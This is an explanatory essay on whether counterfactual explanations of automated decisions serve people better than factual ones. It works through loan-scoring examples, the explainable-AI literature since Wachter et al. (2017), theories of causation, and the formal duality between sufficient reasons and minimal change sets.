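# Do counterfactual explanations serve people better than factual ones?

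## The two kinds of explanation and the claim that one is better

Factual and counterfactual explanations are two ways to explain an automated decision about a person. A factual explanation states what in the actual case produced the outcome. For example, a lender refused a loan because the applicant's income was too low. A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have produced a different outcome. In the same example, the applicant would have received the loan with $15,000 more in income. Since 2017, counterfactual explanations have attracted a large literature in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of complex models understandable. Much of that literature takes for granted that counterfactuals serve the affected person better.

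### One refusal, several explanations

Suppose a lender scores applicants on three features, a feature being one item of information that the system uses about a case. The score goes up by 2 points for every $10,000 of annual income. It goes down by 3 points for every $10,000 of debt and by 4 points for every late payment on record. The lender approves anyone with 4 points or more. An applicant with $40,000 of income, $10,000 of debt and one late payment gets

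$$(2 \times 4) - (3 \times 1) - (4 \times 1) = 1$$

and so misses approval by 3 points.

In full, the factual explanation is that the lender refused because the applicant earns $40,000, owes $10,000 and has paid late once. Three counterfactual explanations alter a single feature:

- If the applicant's income had been $15,000 higher, at $55,000, the score would have been 4 and the lender would have approved.
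- If the applicant had had no debt, the score would again have been 4.
- If the applicant had never paid late, the score would have been 5.

All three counterfactuals are true at once, and so are many others that change two features slightly, such as $7,500 more income and $5,000 less debt. Somebody has to choose which ones to tell the applicant. The applicant also can't act on all of them. Income and debt may change over the coming year, but the late payment has already happened, so the third counterfactual, though true of the system, is useless as advice until the record of that payment expires.

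Factual explanations take several forms. The simplest is a because-sentence, which names one or more facts of the case as causes of the outcome, often leaving others out ("because of a late payment"). A rule also covers other people, as in "IF income is below $55,000, debt is at least $10,000 and there is at least one late payment, THEN refuse." Rules are the oldest form in computing. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, trace them to expert systems such as MYCIN, a medical program that identified bacteria.

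A reason code is a short ranked list of the features that counted most in a decision. US credit law has long required such lists, which it calls "principal reasons". For this applicant the list might be "late payments, debt", since those lowered the score by 4 and 3 points. A feature attribution gives a number for how much each feature pushed the output up or down from a baseline. If the baseline is an applicant with zero on everything, income raised the score by 8, debt lowered it by 3 and the late payment lowered it by 4. A different baseline would give different numbers. With this baseline, income counts in the applicant's favour, although a higher income is also one of the three routes to approval. Both can be true because the attribution measures what the applicant's actual income contributed, while the counterfactual describes what a higher income would have done.

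The counterfactual adds an amount to most of these forms. An applicant who knows only that income counted against them cannot tell whether $41,000 would have been enough. But the counterfactual usually leaves out the other factors, so an applicant who learns that $55,000 would have been enough learns nothing about debt. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, treat counterfactuals and reason codes as related because with either, the decision maker shows the applicant a few features and withholds the rest.

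### The proposal of 2017

The idea of explaining a classifier by what would change its output is older than 2017, but Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave it its present standing in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wrote during a dispute over whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gave people a "right to explanation" of automated decisions. In their view, it gave no legally binding right, and creating one by exposing the model's workings would also be difficult, because modern models are too complicated to explain to a layperson and companies want to protect trade secrets and stop applicants from gaming the system.

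So they started from the person affected by the decision and proposed three aims for an explanation. It should help that person understand why the decision was made, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get the result they want in future. They argued that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic.

Their own example begins "You were denied a loan because your annual income was £30,000" and adds that an income of £45,000 would have brought an offer. It joins a because-sentence to an if-sentence, as does their general definition. The founding text therefore used "because" and "if" together rather than opposing them. It contrasted statements about the facts of a case with attempts to convey the inside of a model, or to approximate the model near one case with something simpler.

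Later writers have mostly kept only the second half, the "if" statement. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, even say that counterfactual explanations do not explicitly answer why a decision was made, only how to get a different one. If they are right, the second half alone does not serve the first of the three aims well.

To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues search for the case closest to the original one that gets the desired output. Written as a constraint, the problem is to minimise the distance $d(x, x')$ subject to $f(x') = y'$. For the computer they wrote it as

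$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's actual data, $x'$ is the altered data to be found, $f(x')$ is the system's output for the altered data, and $y'$ is the output the applicant wants. The squared term penalizes any difference between those two outputs. The second term is the distance between the altered data and the actual data, which keeps the change small. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

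$\lambda$ has to grow because the search can return the applicant's data unchanged when $\lambda$ is too small. Suppose refusal is 0 and approval is 1, so that the squared term is 1 for every refused case and 0 for every approved one, and the nearest approved case is at a distance of 0.6. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the unchanged data gives a total of 0.5, which is less than 0.6, so the search returns it. With $\lambda$ at 1, the unchanged data gives a total of 1, so the search returns the approved case instead. In practice, the software solves the problem repeatedly, raising $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to the desired one. Real models usually return a graded score rather than a yes or no, and for those Wachter and colleagues could use the same optimisation software that trains neural networks.

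Everything now hangs on what "distance" means, since a dollar of income and a late payment have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely people in the data typically differ on it, and then adding up the results:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

A sum of this type tends to favour changing a few features over nudging all of them, and that keeps the explanation short.

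Suppose the deviation among the lender's customers is $25,000 for income, $5,000 for debt and 1 for late payments. Raising income by $15,000 then counts as a distance of 0.6, removing the late payment as 1, and clearing the debt as 2, so the computer returns the income counterfactual. At a lender whose customers have more similar incomes, with a deviation of $10,000, the same raise counts as 1.5, and the nearest counterfactual is the one about the late payment. The result changes because the other customers differ, even though the applicant and the scoring are the same. "Closest" in this formula depends on the spread of the customers' data, which may not match the effort a person would have to make.

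Wachter and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, then searched for what would have to differ for each student to get an average prediction. With an unscaled squared distance, the search produced a grade average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. With the scaled distance above, the grade averages stayed the same and the results were readable, such as an exam score of 33.5 instead of 28.

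For the Black students in the sample, the counterfactual also changed their race to white. This serves the second aim because it shows a person that the prediction depended on race. But as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race played no part.

They argued that counterfactuals are better because people can understand them more easily. A large network has more than ten million parameters and a person can hold about seven items in mind, so an explanation of the network's logic may never be both faithful and comprehensible, whereas a counterfactual is short and requires no knowledge of the model. This is a reason not to explain how the model works internally, but it doesn't count against a reason code, which is just as short. They objected to simplified local models, which often underlie feature attributions, because such models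 can give widely varying estimates of how much a feature matters, and nobody had worked out how to convey their limits to lay readers.

They also conceded that a single counterfactual may point to something the person cannot change while a more useful one goes unmentioned, so they proposed giving people several. The paper's demonstrations, on the law students and a medical dataset about diabetes, show that a computer can find counterfactuals with little computation, but whether people do better with them was a question for psychology.

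### What psychology was taken to have shown

The psychological backing came chiefly from a survey that had appeared a few months earlier, Miller's (2017) *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. Miller reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another, and complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. The survey's first main finding is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of what they had expected. Miller calls what happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. For the loan applicant, the fact is refusal and the foil is approval.

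Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, think this survey, published in a journal in 2019, may have convinced AI researchers that counterfactuals are important. If so, the researchers drew more from the survey than it supports, because "contrastive" and "counterfactual" mean different things. Miller distinguishes the foil in a contrastive question, which is an outcome that did not occur, from a counterfactual, which in the sense that matters for causes is a hypothetical case in which the cause did not occur. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper that draws on the same survey, is more exact and applies "contrastive" specifically to why-questions.

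A contrastive explanation is any answer to "why this outcome rather than that one?", and it may be worded as a factual or a counterfactual statement. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, gives the example of an image classifier that labels a bird a crow. Someone asks why it chose crow rather than magpie. Mentioning the beak, feathers and feet doesn't answer the question, since magpies have them too. A good answer cites a difference between the birds, such as the magpie's white colouring. "Because this bird has no white on it" is a factual answer of this kind.

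The loan example works the same way. Suppose a neighbour with the same income and debt, but no late payment, was approved with 5 points. The applicant asks why the lender refused one of them and approved the other. The answer "Because you have paid late once and your neighbour never has" is fully contrastive, and both cases in it are real. So even if every why-question has a foil, which some philosophers deny, that is a reason to cite the facts that make the difference between the two outcomes, but not by itself a reason to prefer counterfactual explanations to factual ones.

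Byrne (2019), a psychologist who studies how people imagine alternatives to reality, supplied evidence that bears more directly on the wording. *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* brought findings from experiments on human reasoning to a major AI conference. The article is often cited in support of counterfactuals in general, but Byrne cautions in the abstract that not all counterfactuals are equally helpful to human comprehension.

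### Four claims in one

"Counterfactual explanations are better for people" runs together at least four claims, and each needs its own test.

1. People understand the system better. The usual measure is prediction accuracy, meaning how often a study participant correctly says what the system will decide in a new case. Someone who has understood the lender's score should know that it will approve an applicant with $50,000 of income, $10,000 of debt and no late payments.
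2. People decide better. A loan officer who sees the system's advice ought to follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers look at reliance, which is how often a person follows the advice, rightly or wrongly. An applicant wondering whether to contest a refusal faces a decision of this sort too.
3. People get a better outcome next time. This is the promise of recourse, the ability of a person to obtain a better decision by changing something within their power.
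4. People are more satisfied. Here researchers ask participants to rate how much they like an explanation, or how far they trust the system after reading it.

An explanation can succeed on one measure and fail on another. An applicant who learns that $55,000 would have been enough may find a better-paid job, reapply and get the loan without learning that debt matters. Another may know every weight in the formula and predict every decision correctly, but have no way to earn more or owe less. Warren and colleagues class measures such as accuracy as objective and ratings of trust and satisfaction as subjective. They worry that people may prefer an explanation they learn nothing from, which would leave them trusting the system more than they have reason to.

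A fair test of any of the four must also compare counterfactual explanations with decent factual ones. A comparison with no explanation can show only that an explanation helps. Keane and colleagues illustrate the appeal of counterfactuals by comparing "if you earned $1k more", followed by the promise of a loan, with a factual explanation in which the bank tells the customer only that their profile resembles those of other applicants it refused. The first is of course more useful, since the second contains nothing about the customer's income, debts or record. A good factual explanation would also be more useful than the second.

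Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, use a much closer pair. In one version the bank refused because the customer asked for a high amount, and in the other it would have approved if the customer had asked for a lower one. Neither version contains a figure, so any difference in how people respond is more plausibly due to the wording. When a counterfactual with a threshold beats a because-sentence without one, the threshold may explain the whole advantage.

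A writer can often turn one form into the other with little loss. Wachter and colleagues take an old expert-system explanation, that a tax cut is appropriate because inflation is high and there is a trade deficit, and rewrite it as two counterfactuals: if inflation had been lower, or if there had been no trade deficit, the system would not have recommended the cut. This makes it more important to know whether an experimenter compared two wordings or two amounts of information.

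### Many methods, few tests

While these questions remained open, computer scientists kept producing methods for generating counterfactuals. In 2020, Verma and colleagues collected 39 papers that proposed such algorithms. A few months later, Keane and colleagues listed 100 distinct methods, 48 of them missing from the two reviews of the year before. By 2025 there were more than 350, according to *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025). The number has clearly grown, but the reviewers searched in different ways, so these figures do not give an exact rate of growth.

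Tests with people did not keep pace. Of the 117 papers that Keane and colleagues examined in 2021, 36 (31 per cent) reported a user study. Only 25 (21 per cent) tested the method they proposed, and only 7 of the 100 papers proposing a method compared it with another in a user study. Later papers, including the one by Warren and colleagues, give 21 per cent as the share with any user testing, which understates it. Many of the studies had few participants or weak statistics, and many compared counterfactuals only with no explanation. The proportion of papers with a user study was also falling as the field grew. Most of the studies found counterfactuals useful, but some found that they took more mental effort and did no better than the alternatives.

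Researchers evaluated explanations with computed measures rather than with people. The main measures were proximity (how small the change is) and sparsity (how few features it changes). Keane and colleagues doubt that either can safely replace human judgement. For example, a house with 2.312 rooms is very close to a house with 2 rooms, but it would make no sense to a buyer. Papers that give a number for sparsity recommend changing anywhere from one or two features to as many as thirty.

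More recent work supports this doubt. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) cites a 2024 user study in which counterfactuals chosen for proximity and sparsity often failed to match what users preferred. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared a full set of the standard measures with people's ratings on three datasets. The correlations were generally weak and varied considerably between datasets.

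The third claim, about outcomes, went longest without a test. It is also closest to the reason most people would give for wanting a counterfactual. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) separates counterfactual explanations from recourse. It defines a counterfactual explanation as a minimal change to the input that alters the prediction, useful mainly for auditing a system, and recourse as a recommendation that a person can carry out. Yet most researchers on recourse had assumed that counterfactuals were the best way to provide it. Upadhyay and colleagues describe their experiments, published eight years after the original proposal, as the first user study to test this assumption.

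## The philosophical case for and against

Wachter and colleagues gave their proposal little philosophical support. As White and d’Avila Garcez (2021) point out in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, the proposal moves directly from a condition on knowledge to a definition of counterfactual explanations. The condition comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who suggested that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Even if this is right about knowledge, it doesn't show that counterfactual statements make good explanations.

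The philosophy of causation offers a stronger case, which goes like this:

1. To explain an event is to give information about its causes.
2. A cause makes a difference. Without it, the event would not have happened.
3. Anyone who asks why something happened has an alternative in mind.
4. So an explanation should convey what would have made the difference between the outcome and that alternative.
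5. So an explanation should take the form of a counterfactual.

Many philosophers of causation accept something close to the first four claims. The fifth doesn't follow from them.

### Causes as difference-makers

For some decades after 1948, the standard view, from Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, was that a scientist explains an event by deducing it from general laws and the facts of the case. But such a deduction can include irrelevant facts. White and d'Avila Garcez repeat a well-known example. Every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy, and John Jones regularly takes them, so John Jones avoids pregnancy. The deduction is valid, but the pills don't explain why he avoids pregnancy.

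An explanation based on a lender's records could have the same defect. Suppose that every applicant who rents a home and owes more than $50,000 is refused, although the lender ignores whether applicants rent. A tenant who owes $60,000 could deduce their own refusal from that generalisation and might conclude that buying a home would help. The remedy in both cases is to ask what would have happened without the suspect fact. Jones would still not have become pregnant without the pills, and the lender would still have refused the tenant if they had not been renting.

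In "Causation" (1973), David Lewis built a theory on that test. An event depends causally on an earlier one if it would not have happened without the earlier one, and causes lead to their effects through chains of such dependence. To decide what would have happened, Lewis used possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could have gone. He asked whether the later event happens in the worlds most similar to ours where the earlier event does not. The formula of Wachter and colleagues similarly searches for the closest approved case, but uses a measured distance in place of similarity. In "Causal Explanation" (1986), Lewis held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history.

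James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) kept the link between causes and "if" statements but replaced similar worlds with interventions. Roughly, X causes Y if someone could change Y by changing X without changing anything else that independently affects Y. Woodward requires an explanation to answer a "what-if-things-had-been-different question" (quoted in Beckers, 2022, *Causal Explanations and XAI*). This theory suits software unusually well because a lender can delete a late payment from an applicant's data and rerun its model, whereas nobody can rerun the applicant's life without it.

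Someone might object that an applicant wants the lender's reasons, not the causes of a software output. A loan officer can give reasons, such as a belief that people who pay late are unreliable. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, published in *Minds and Machines*, argues that the outputs of opaque models can't be explained this way. On one view it considers, a reason shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective, so the decision-maker must have recognisable beliefs and concerns. Opaque models don't meet that condition, and the article concludes that causal explanations fit their outputs better. The lender still has to justify using the model at all, but a statement about one applicant's income can't do that, because the justification concerns the whole system.

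### Contrast without an "if"

Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that a why-question is incomplete until its contrast is specified. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean why Adam ate it rather than someone else, why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than leaving it alone, and each question needs its own answer. Woodward also holds that a causal explanation of an outcome explains why it occurred rather than some alternative.

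A contrastive question can have an entirely factual answer. Peter Lipton's "Contrastive Explanation" (1990) gives a general recipe. To explain why one thing happened and another did not, Lipton says, one should cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the events that led to the second not happening. A standard example is paresis, a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in few of them. Syphilis is a good answer to why Jones developed paresis and Smith, who never had syphilis, did not, but a poor answer to why Jones developed it when most people with syphilis do not.

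When a lender refuses a loan, the alternative is often approval of the same applicant, so there may be no second person to compare with. The lender can still answer with a "because" sentence: "We refused because, with your debt and payment record, we require an income of $55,000 and yours is $40,000." This describes no imaginary case, but it states the threshold, so the applicant can work out that $55,000 would have been enough.

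The argument for counterfactuals is mistaken because a theory of what makes explanations true doesn't establish how to word them. If causes are difference-makers, then "because your income was $40,000" already implies that some other income would have led to a different decision, so the theory applies equally to factual and counterfactual wordings. Preferring the counterfactual wording requires a further premise, that people miss this implication when they read "because". That may be true, but only experiments with readers can support it.

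### Two grounds for one refusal

Suppose a lender refuses anyone who earns under $30,000 or has a bankruptcy on record, and approves everyone else. An applicant who earns $25,000 and has a bankruptcy fails on both grounds.

| Income | Bankruptcy | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 (actual) | yes (actual) | refuse |
| $30,000 | yes | refuse |
| $25,000 | no | refuse |
| $30,000 | no | approve |

A factual explanation can easily state that the lender refused because the applicant earns too little and has been bankrupt, either of which was enough. But "if you had earned $30,000, we would have approved" is false, because the bankruptcy would still have led to a refusal, and "if you had not been bankrupt, we would have approved" is false because of the low income. The simple counterfactual test therefore wrongly implies that neither fact caused the refusal, although the lender's policy names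 both.

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient on its own, so that removing any one of them would not change it. Lewis set symmetrical cases of this aside in 1973 because he had no firm opinions about them against which to test a theory. They are harder to set aside in lending. The weaker an applicant's file, the more likely it is to contain several grounds for refusal, so this problem probably affects applicants with the worst prospects most often.

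A counterfactual explanation can change both facts together. With an income of $30,000 and no bankruptcy, the applicant would have got the loan. This leaves open whether one of the changes would have been enough. If the applicant also learns that no smaller change would have worked, they can infer that each ground was enough by itself for refusal, an instance of a formal duality between counterfactual and factual explanations.

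Joint changes are also hard to search for. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe a job applicant whom a model rejects. It may be that she still wouldn't have got an interview if only her race were changed to white, or only her gender to male, but that a white man with her record would have got one. To rule out discrimination, someone has to test every combination of the characteristics that shouldn't count, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of characteristics. Ten characteristics with two possible values each give 1,023 combinations to test.

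A more theoretical reply is to improve the definition of a cause. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed definitions of "actual causation", meaning what caused one particular event. Their 2005 definition allows a test against an altered background, within limits. If there had been no bankruptcy, the low income would have decided the matter, so the low income counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does the bankruptcy. Halpern's later version is stricter and allows other facts to be held fixed only at their actual values. With the bankruptcy still on file, changing the income alone does not alter the decision. Both facts must change, so the pair caused the refusal and each ground is only part of a cause.

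Beckers instead moves back towards factual explanation. On this account, a fact is an actual cause if it belongs to a minimal set of facts that guarantees the outcome, and if some other value in its place would not have done so. Suppose that income and bankruptcy don't affect each other. An income of $25,000 guarantees refusal whatever the bankruptcy record, and an income of $30,000 does not. So the low income is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the bankruptcy. This matches the lender's policy. More generally, Beckers says that a concise counterfactual explanation is good when available, but often it isn't, and a weaker notion of explanation has to do.

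The weaker notion can still guide action. Beckers describes a lender that approves a loan when income plus five times savings exceeds $225,000. An applicant has an income of $250,000 and savings of $125,000, made up of a $50,000 deposit and 30 per cent of the income. Even with no income, the applicant would have been approved, because five times the deposit is $250,000. No counterfactual about income therefore explains the approval. But the income was also enough without any savings. An applicant thinking of spending the savings would want to know that, and that an income of $200,000 would not be enough on its own.

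In the two-ground case, raising the applicant's income to $30,000 would remove one ground for refusal, but the bankruptcy would still rule out the loan. If the bankruptcy belongs to someone else with the same name, the applicant has good reason to get it removed from the file, even though that alone would not have changed this decision. A lender that listed only the changes sufficient for approval might never identify the bankruptcy as a separate ground.

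Beckers also gives an example in which no counterfactual explanation exists, even if several facts can be changed together. A company hires a candidate only if neither Billy nor Cindy rejects them. Billy rejects religious people and Cindy rejects everyone else. A religious candidate applies and Billy rejects them. "If you had not been religious, we would have hired you" is false, because Cindy would then have rejected them, and the candidate's religion is the only input that could be changed. The company would therefore pass a fairness test that checks only whether a different religion would have changed the outcome. The case is artificial, since the company would never hire anyone, but it shows that a person can have a true and serious complaint ("Billy rejected me because I am religious") that no change to the input would reveal.

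### One point across the boundary

White and d'Avila Garcez object even to true counterfactuals, whereas overdetermination concerns false or missing ones. In their example, a bank refuses Mr Jones, a 45-year-old graduate with an income of $32,000, but would have approved him at $35,000. This identifies one point on the other side of the decision boundary, but it doesn't show how much income matters compared with other features, whether its effect is gradual or begins suddenly at $35,000, or how it interacts with other features. For example, $34,000 might have been enough if Mr Jones had also enrolled on an MBA. They ask readers to imagine physicists offering a list of such cases as an explanation instead of looking for the equation behind them.

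The points-based lender from the previous section makes the objection concrete. Under its formula (2 points for each $10,000 of income, minus 3 for each $10,000 of debt and 4 for each late payment, with 4 needed), the refused applicant would have got the loan at $55,000. Now imagine a second lender that approves everyone who earns at least $55,000 and looks at nothing else. It could give this applicant exactly the same counterfactual. Yet the two lenders disagree about many other people:

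- Someone with $50,000 of income, $10,000 of debt and no late payments gets 7 points and a loan from the first lender, and a refusal from the second.
- Someone with $60,000 of income, $30,000 of debt and no late payments gets 3 points and a refusal from the first, and a loan from the second.

An applicant who knows only about the $55,000 cannot tell which lender they are dealing with, which also matters for planning. Suppose they get a raise to $52,000 and pay off the debt, but still have the one late payment on record. The first lender would give them 6.4 points and approve them, while the second would refuse.

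On reading that an income of $55,000 would have been enough to get a loan, most people would assume that $60,000 would be enough as well and that income affects every application in the same way. They base those guesses on what they already know about lending, and a complex model may not behave as they expect. Much of the understanding that a counterfactual seems to provide may come from a rule that the reader supplies.

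A complete factual explanation of the form "refused because..." would distinguish the two lenders, since it would mention debt and late payments at the first and only income at the second, but it would not give the amounts. A reason code that lists one or two features could hide the difference entirely. An IF-THEN rule for refusals covers other people, but it does not show what happens to anyone who falls outside it. The objection therefore applies to most short explanations, whether factual or counterfactual.

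Woodward's own definition asks for more than any of them. An explanation of why $Y$ has the value $y$ must contain the actual value $x$ of the cause and a generalisation $G$ that connects the two. The generalisation must be at least approximately correct about the actual case and about some intervention that would have changed the outcome:

$$G(x) = y, \qquad G(x') = y' \neq y$$

The points formula, together with the applicant's score of 1 and the pass mark of 4, meets this definition. So a lender can satisfy the most influential counterfactual theory of explanation with a few factual sentences. The applicant can then work out any counterfactual they want, including ones the lender did not consider. Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock proposed in 2003 that an explanation is deeper the more what-if questions people can answer with its generalisation. By that measure, the formula is a much deeper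 explanation than a single counterfactual.

Real models seldom have a formula this simple. White and d’Avila Garcez favour methods that fit an equation to the model's behaviour around one case and give some counterfactuals alongside it. One such method, CLEAR, also reports the equation's error. In an example from a standard dataset about people's incomes, changing a person's status to "married" moves the model's output to 0.57, while the equation predicts 0.61, an error of 0.04. But White and d’Avila Garcez accept that an equation accurate enough to be useful may be too complicated for a bank customer. For that reader they suggest a bar chart of the most important features plus a few counterfactuals. So despite the title of their paper, they would give the public a mixture of factual and counterfactual explanation.

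### Counterfactuals about race

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) argue in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* that it is often unclear what would be different if a counterfactual about a social category were true. They imagine Nora, who earns $40,000 and whose mortgage application an algorithm rejects. "If Nora's annual income had been $60,000, she would have received the loan" raises no special problem, because it is clear what would be different. But "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied the loan" requires a second Nora who differs from the first only in race.

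Whether there could be such a person depends on what race is, and Kasirzadeh and Smart discuss the main views. If race is a biological trait like hair texture, one can imagine changing it alone, but Kasirzadeh and Smart regard that view as scientifically outdated and harmful. If races don't exist, as sceptics hold, there is nothing to change. Social constructivists hold that history and relations of power created racial categories. On that view, being Latina is tied to much else in Nora's life, so it is unclear what would be left to hold fixed if her race changed. Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that the usual method may commit its users to the biological view without their noticing.

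Kasirzadeh and Smart also object to the idea of a "similar" world. Lewis's theory has a well-known difficulty with the statement that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. The statement sounds true, but a world after a nuclear war is very unlike ours, so under the theory the most similar world seems to be one in which he presses the button and nothing happens. Lewis answered by ranking which differences count most, beginning with large violations of the laws of nature. Nobody has a comparable ranking for social facts, so it is unclear whether the Nora who is not Latina should keep her postcode, her school and her parents' savings. Kasirzadeh and Smart regard the answer as partly a value judgement. They want designers to state what they take race to be, whom they consulted, and what they held fixed and why. They don't call for a ban on counterfactuals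 of this kind.

Their argument is stronger against claims about Nora than against claims about the software. If the model has a column for race, an auditor can change the entry and run the model again. The result is well defined whatever race is, and if the decision flips, the entry affected it. Huang and Grote treat such a result as strong grounds for contesting a decision. The test is much less informative when the decision doesn't flip, because a model can use postcode as a stand-in for race, and changing the race entry doesn't change the postcode. The auditor then has to decide which of Nora's other features should change along with her race, and so faces the questions that Kasirzadeh and Smart raise.

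A factual wording doesn't avoid the problem. "The lender refused Nora because she is Latina" mentions no imaginary person, but under a theory that defines causes as things that make a difference to the outcome, the sentence is true only if a suitable counterfactual is also true.

### Recourse and its critics

Even if counterfactuals explain little, people may be entitled to them in order to plan their lives. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, start from the fact that people make long plans in which each step depends on the one before. Someone may want a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a better job, and the job to support a family, so a refusal threatens the whole plan. They cite a New Jersey study in which 42 per cent of people with a suspended driving licence reported losing their jobs, and 45 per cent of those who did could not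 find another. People can sensibly make such plans only if they can count on some way to put things right when an institution decides against them.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe recourse as a "modally robust" good, a term based on the philosopher Philip Pettit's work. A robust good delivers a benefit across a range of possible circumstances, not only the actual ones. Friendship is an example, because a friend would still favour you if your luck changed. Similarly, a person with recourse could reverse bad decisions in many situations, including ones that never arise. They offer a second argument for readers who think about morality in terms of dignity rather than consequences. On a broadly Kantian view, dignity rests on the capacity to set goals and direct one's own life, and a person cannot do that under rules that nobody will explain.

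This is a good argument for recourse, but it supports counterfactual explanations less directly. A single counterfactual comes after a refusal and concerns one decision. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe the value of a lasting ability to plan, which a published rule, where available, would support better because people could consult it before they applied. They acknowledge that an explanation need not provide recourse, and they warn that very burdensome advice can do harm. Someone whose eyesight disqualifies them as a pilot gains little from hearing that risky surgery would fix the problem, and may blame themselves for not having it.

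In *From Explanation to Recommendation*, Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022) argue that recourse isn't a kind of explanation. "If you were younger, the loan would have been approved" may explain a decision, but the applicant can't act on it. Advice can also work without explaining anything. Suppose age was the main reason a loan was refused, but paying off some debt would also have led to approval. A system built for recourse leaves age out, since nobody can change it, and recommends paying off the debt. The applicant can follow this advice successfully and never learn that age was the main reason for the refusal. Recourse can therefore hide bias. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien mention work on a simplified model of criminal risk scores in which race was among the features that most often reversed a person's classification, yet advice restricted to what people can change would never mention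 race.

Sullivan and Verreault-Julien propose treating recourse as a recommendation problem, like choosing a few items out of thousands to show a customer. Their suggested standard is the economist Amartya Sen's "capability approach", which judges a person's situation by the real opportunities they have. On this view, advice is good if it gives the applicant options they could actually take up. How to present those options is a separate question, and Sullivan and Verreault-Julien allow that user studies may support a form other than counterfactuals.

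Huang and Grote add that recourse assumes a cooperative setting, in which the model has decided properly and the applicant should change. People who contest a decision assume instead that something went wrong and the institution should revoke it. They also need different information. An applicant can act on facts such as income or work experience, whereas the facts that make a decision unlawful or unfair are mostly ones like race, age and sex, which people can't easily change. So one counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes, though Wachter and colleagues had hoped it would.

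Another objection concerns which counterfactual is chosen, not the counterfactual form itself. Huang and Grote describe Kenji, a rejected job applicant whom a model would have selected if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. If the extra year is the smaller change, a standard search returns that counterfactual, and Kenji goes to get more experience. This result would suit an employer with something to hide, and Huang and Grote call picking whichever true counterfactual suits the decision-maker "explanation hacking". A factual explanation is no safeguard either, because Kenji's lack of experience might really be the main reason for his rejection, and a reason code would correctly report it. Huang and Grote argue that he would still have a case, because a white applicant with the same record would have been selected. To learn this, Kenji needs the counterfactual about race,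 which nobody has an incentive to give him.

Even the right counterfactual may not be enough to support a complaint about a decision. Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder, did badly on personality tests that employers used to screen candidates for low-skill service jobs. His complaint depended on the claim that he would have got interviews with better test results. It also depended on two facts outside the model, that his condition had lowered his results and that it had little bearing on how well he could do the work. Huang and Grote suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, so that the institution no longer decides alone which counterfactuals they see.

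## What can be proved and checked about each kind

The refusal on two grounds had two short factual explanations and no true counterfactual that changed only one feature. The points-based refusal had three such counterfactuals, but its full factual explanation needed all three facts about the applicant. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved a theorem in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* that accounts for both patterns. Under this theorem, anyone with the complete list of factual explanations of a certain type can derive the complete list of counterfactual ones, and vice versa, without going back to the model.

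### Two lists that determine each other

The factual explanations in the theorem are sufficient reasons, which are minimal sets of facts about a case that guarantee the outcome whatever its other features are. The counterfactual explanations are minimal change sets, which are sets of features whose change can reverse the outcome while the rest stay fixed. A set of either kind is minimal if every member is necessary, so one case can have several minimal sets of different sizes.

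Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every minimal change set. The facts in a sufficient reason guarantee the decision, so the decision cannot reverse while all of them stay the same. Changing the features in a minimal change set can reverse the decision, so that set must include at least one feature from the sufficient reason.

Conversely, a set of facts guarantees the outcome if it shares a member with every minimal change set. If it didn't guarantee the outcome, some change to the remaining features would reverse the decision, and those features would include a minimal change set that shares no member with the facts. So the sufficient reasons are exactly the smallest sets that overlap with every minimal change set, and the minimal change sets are exactly the smallest sets that overlap with every sufficient reason.

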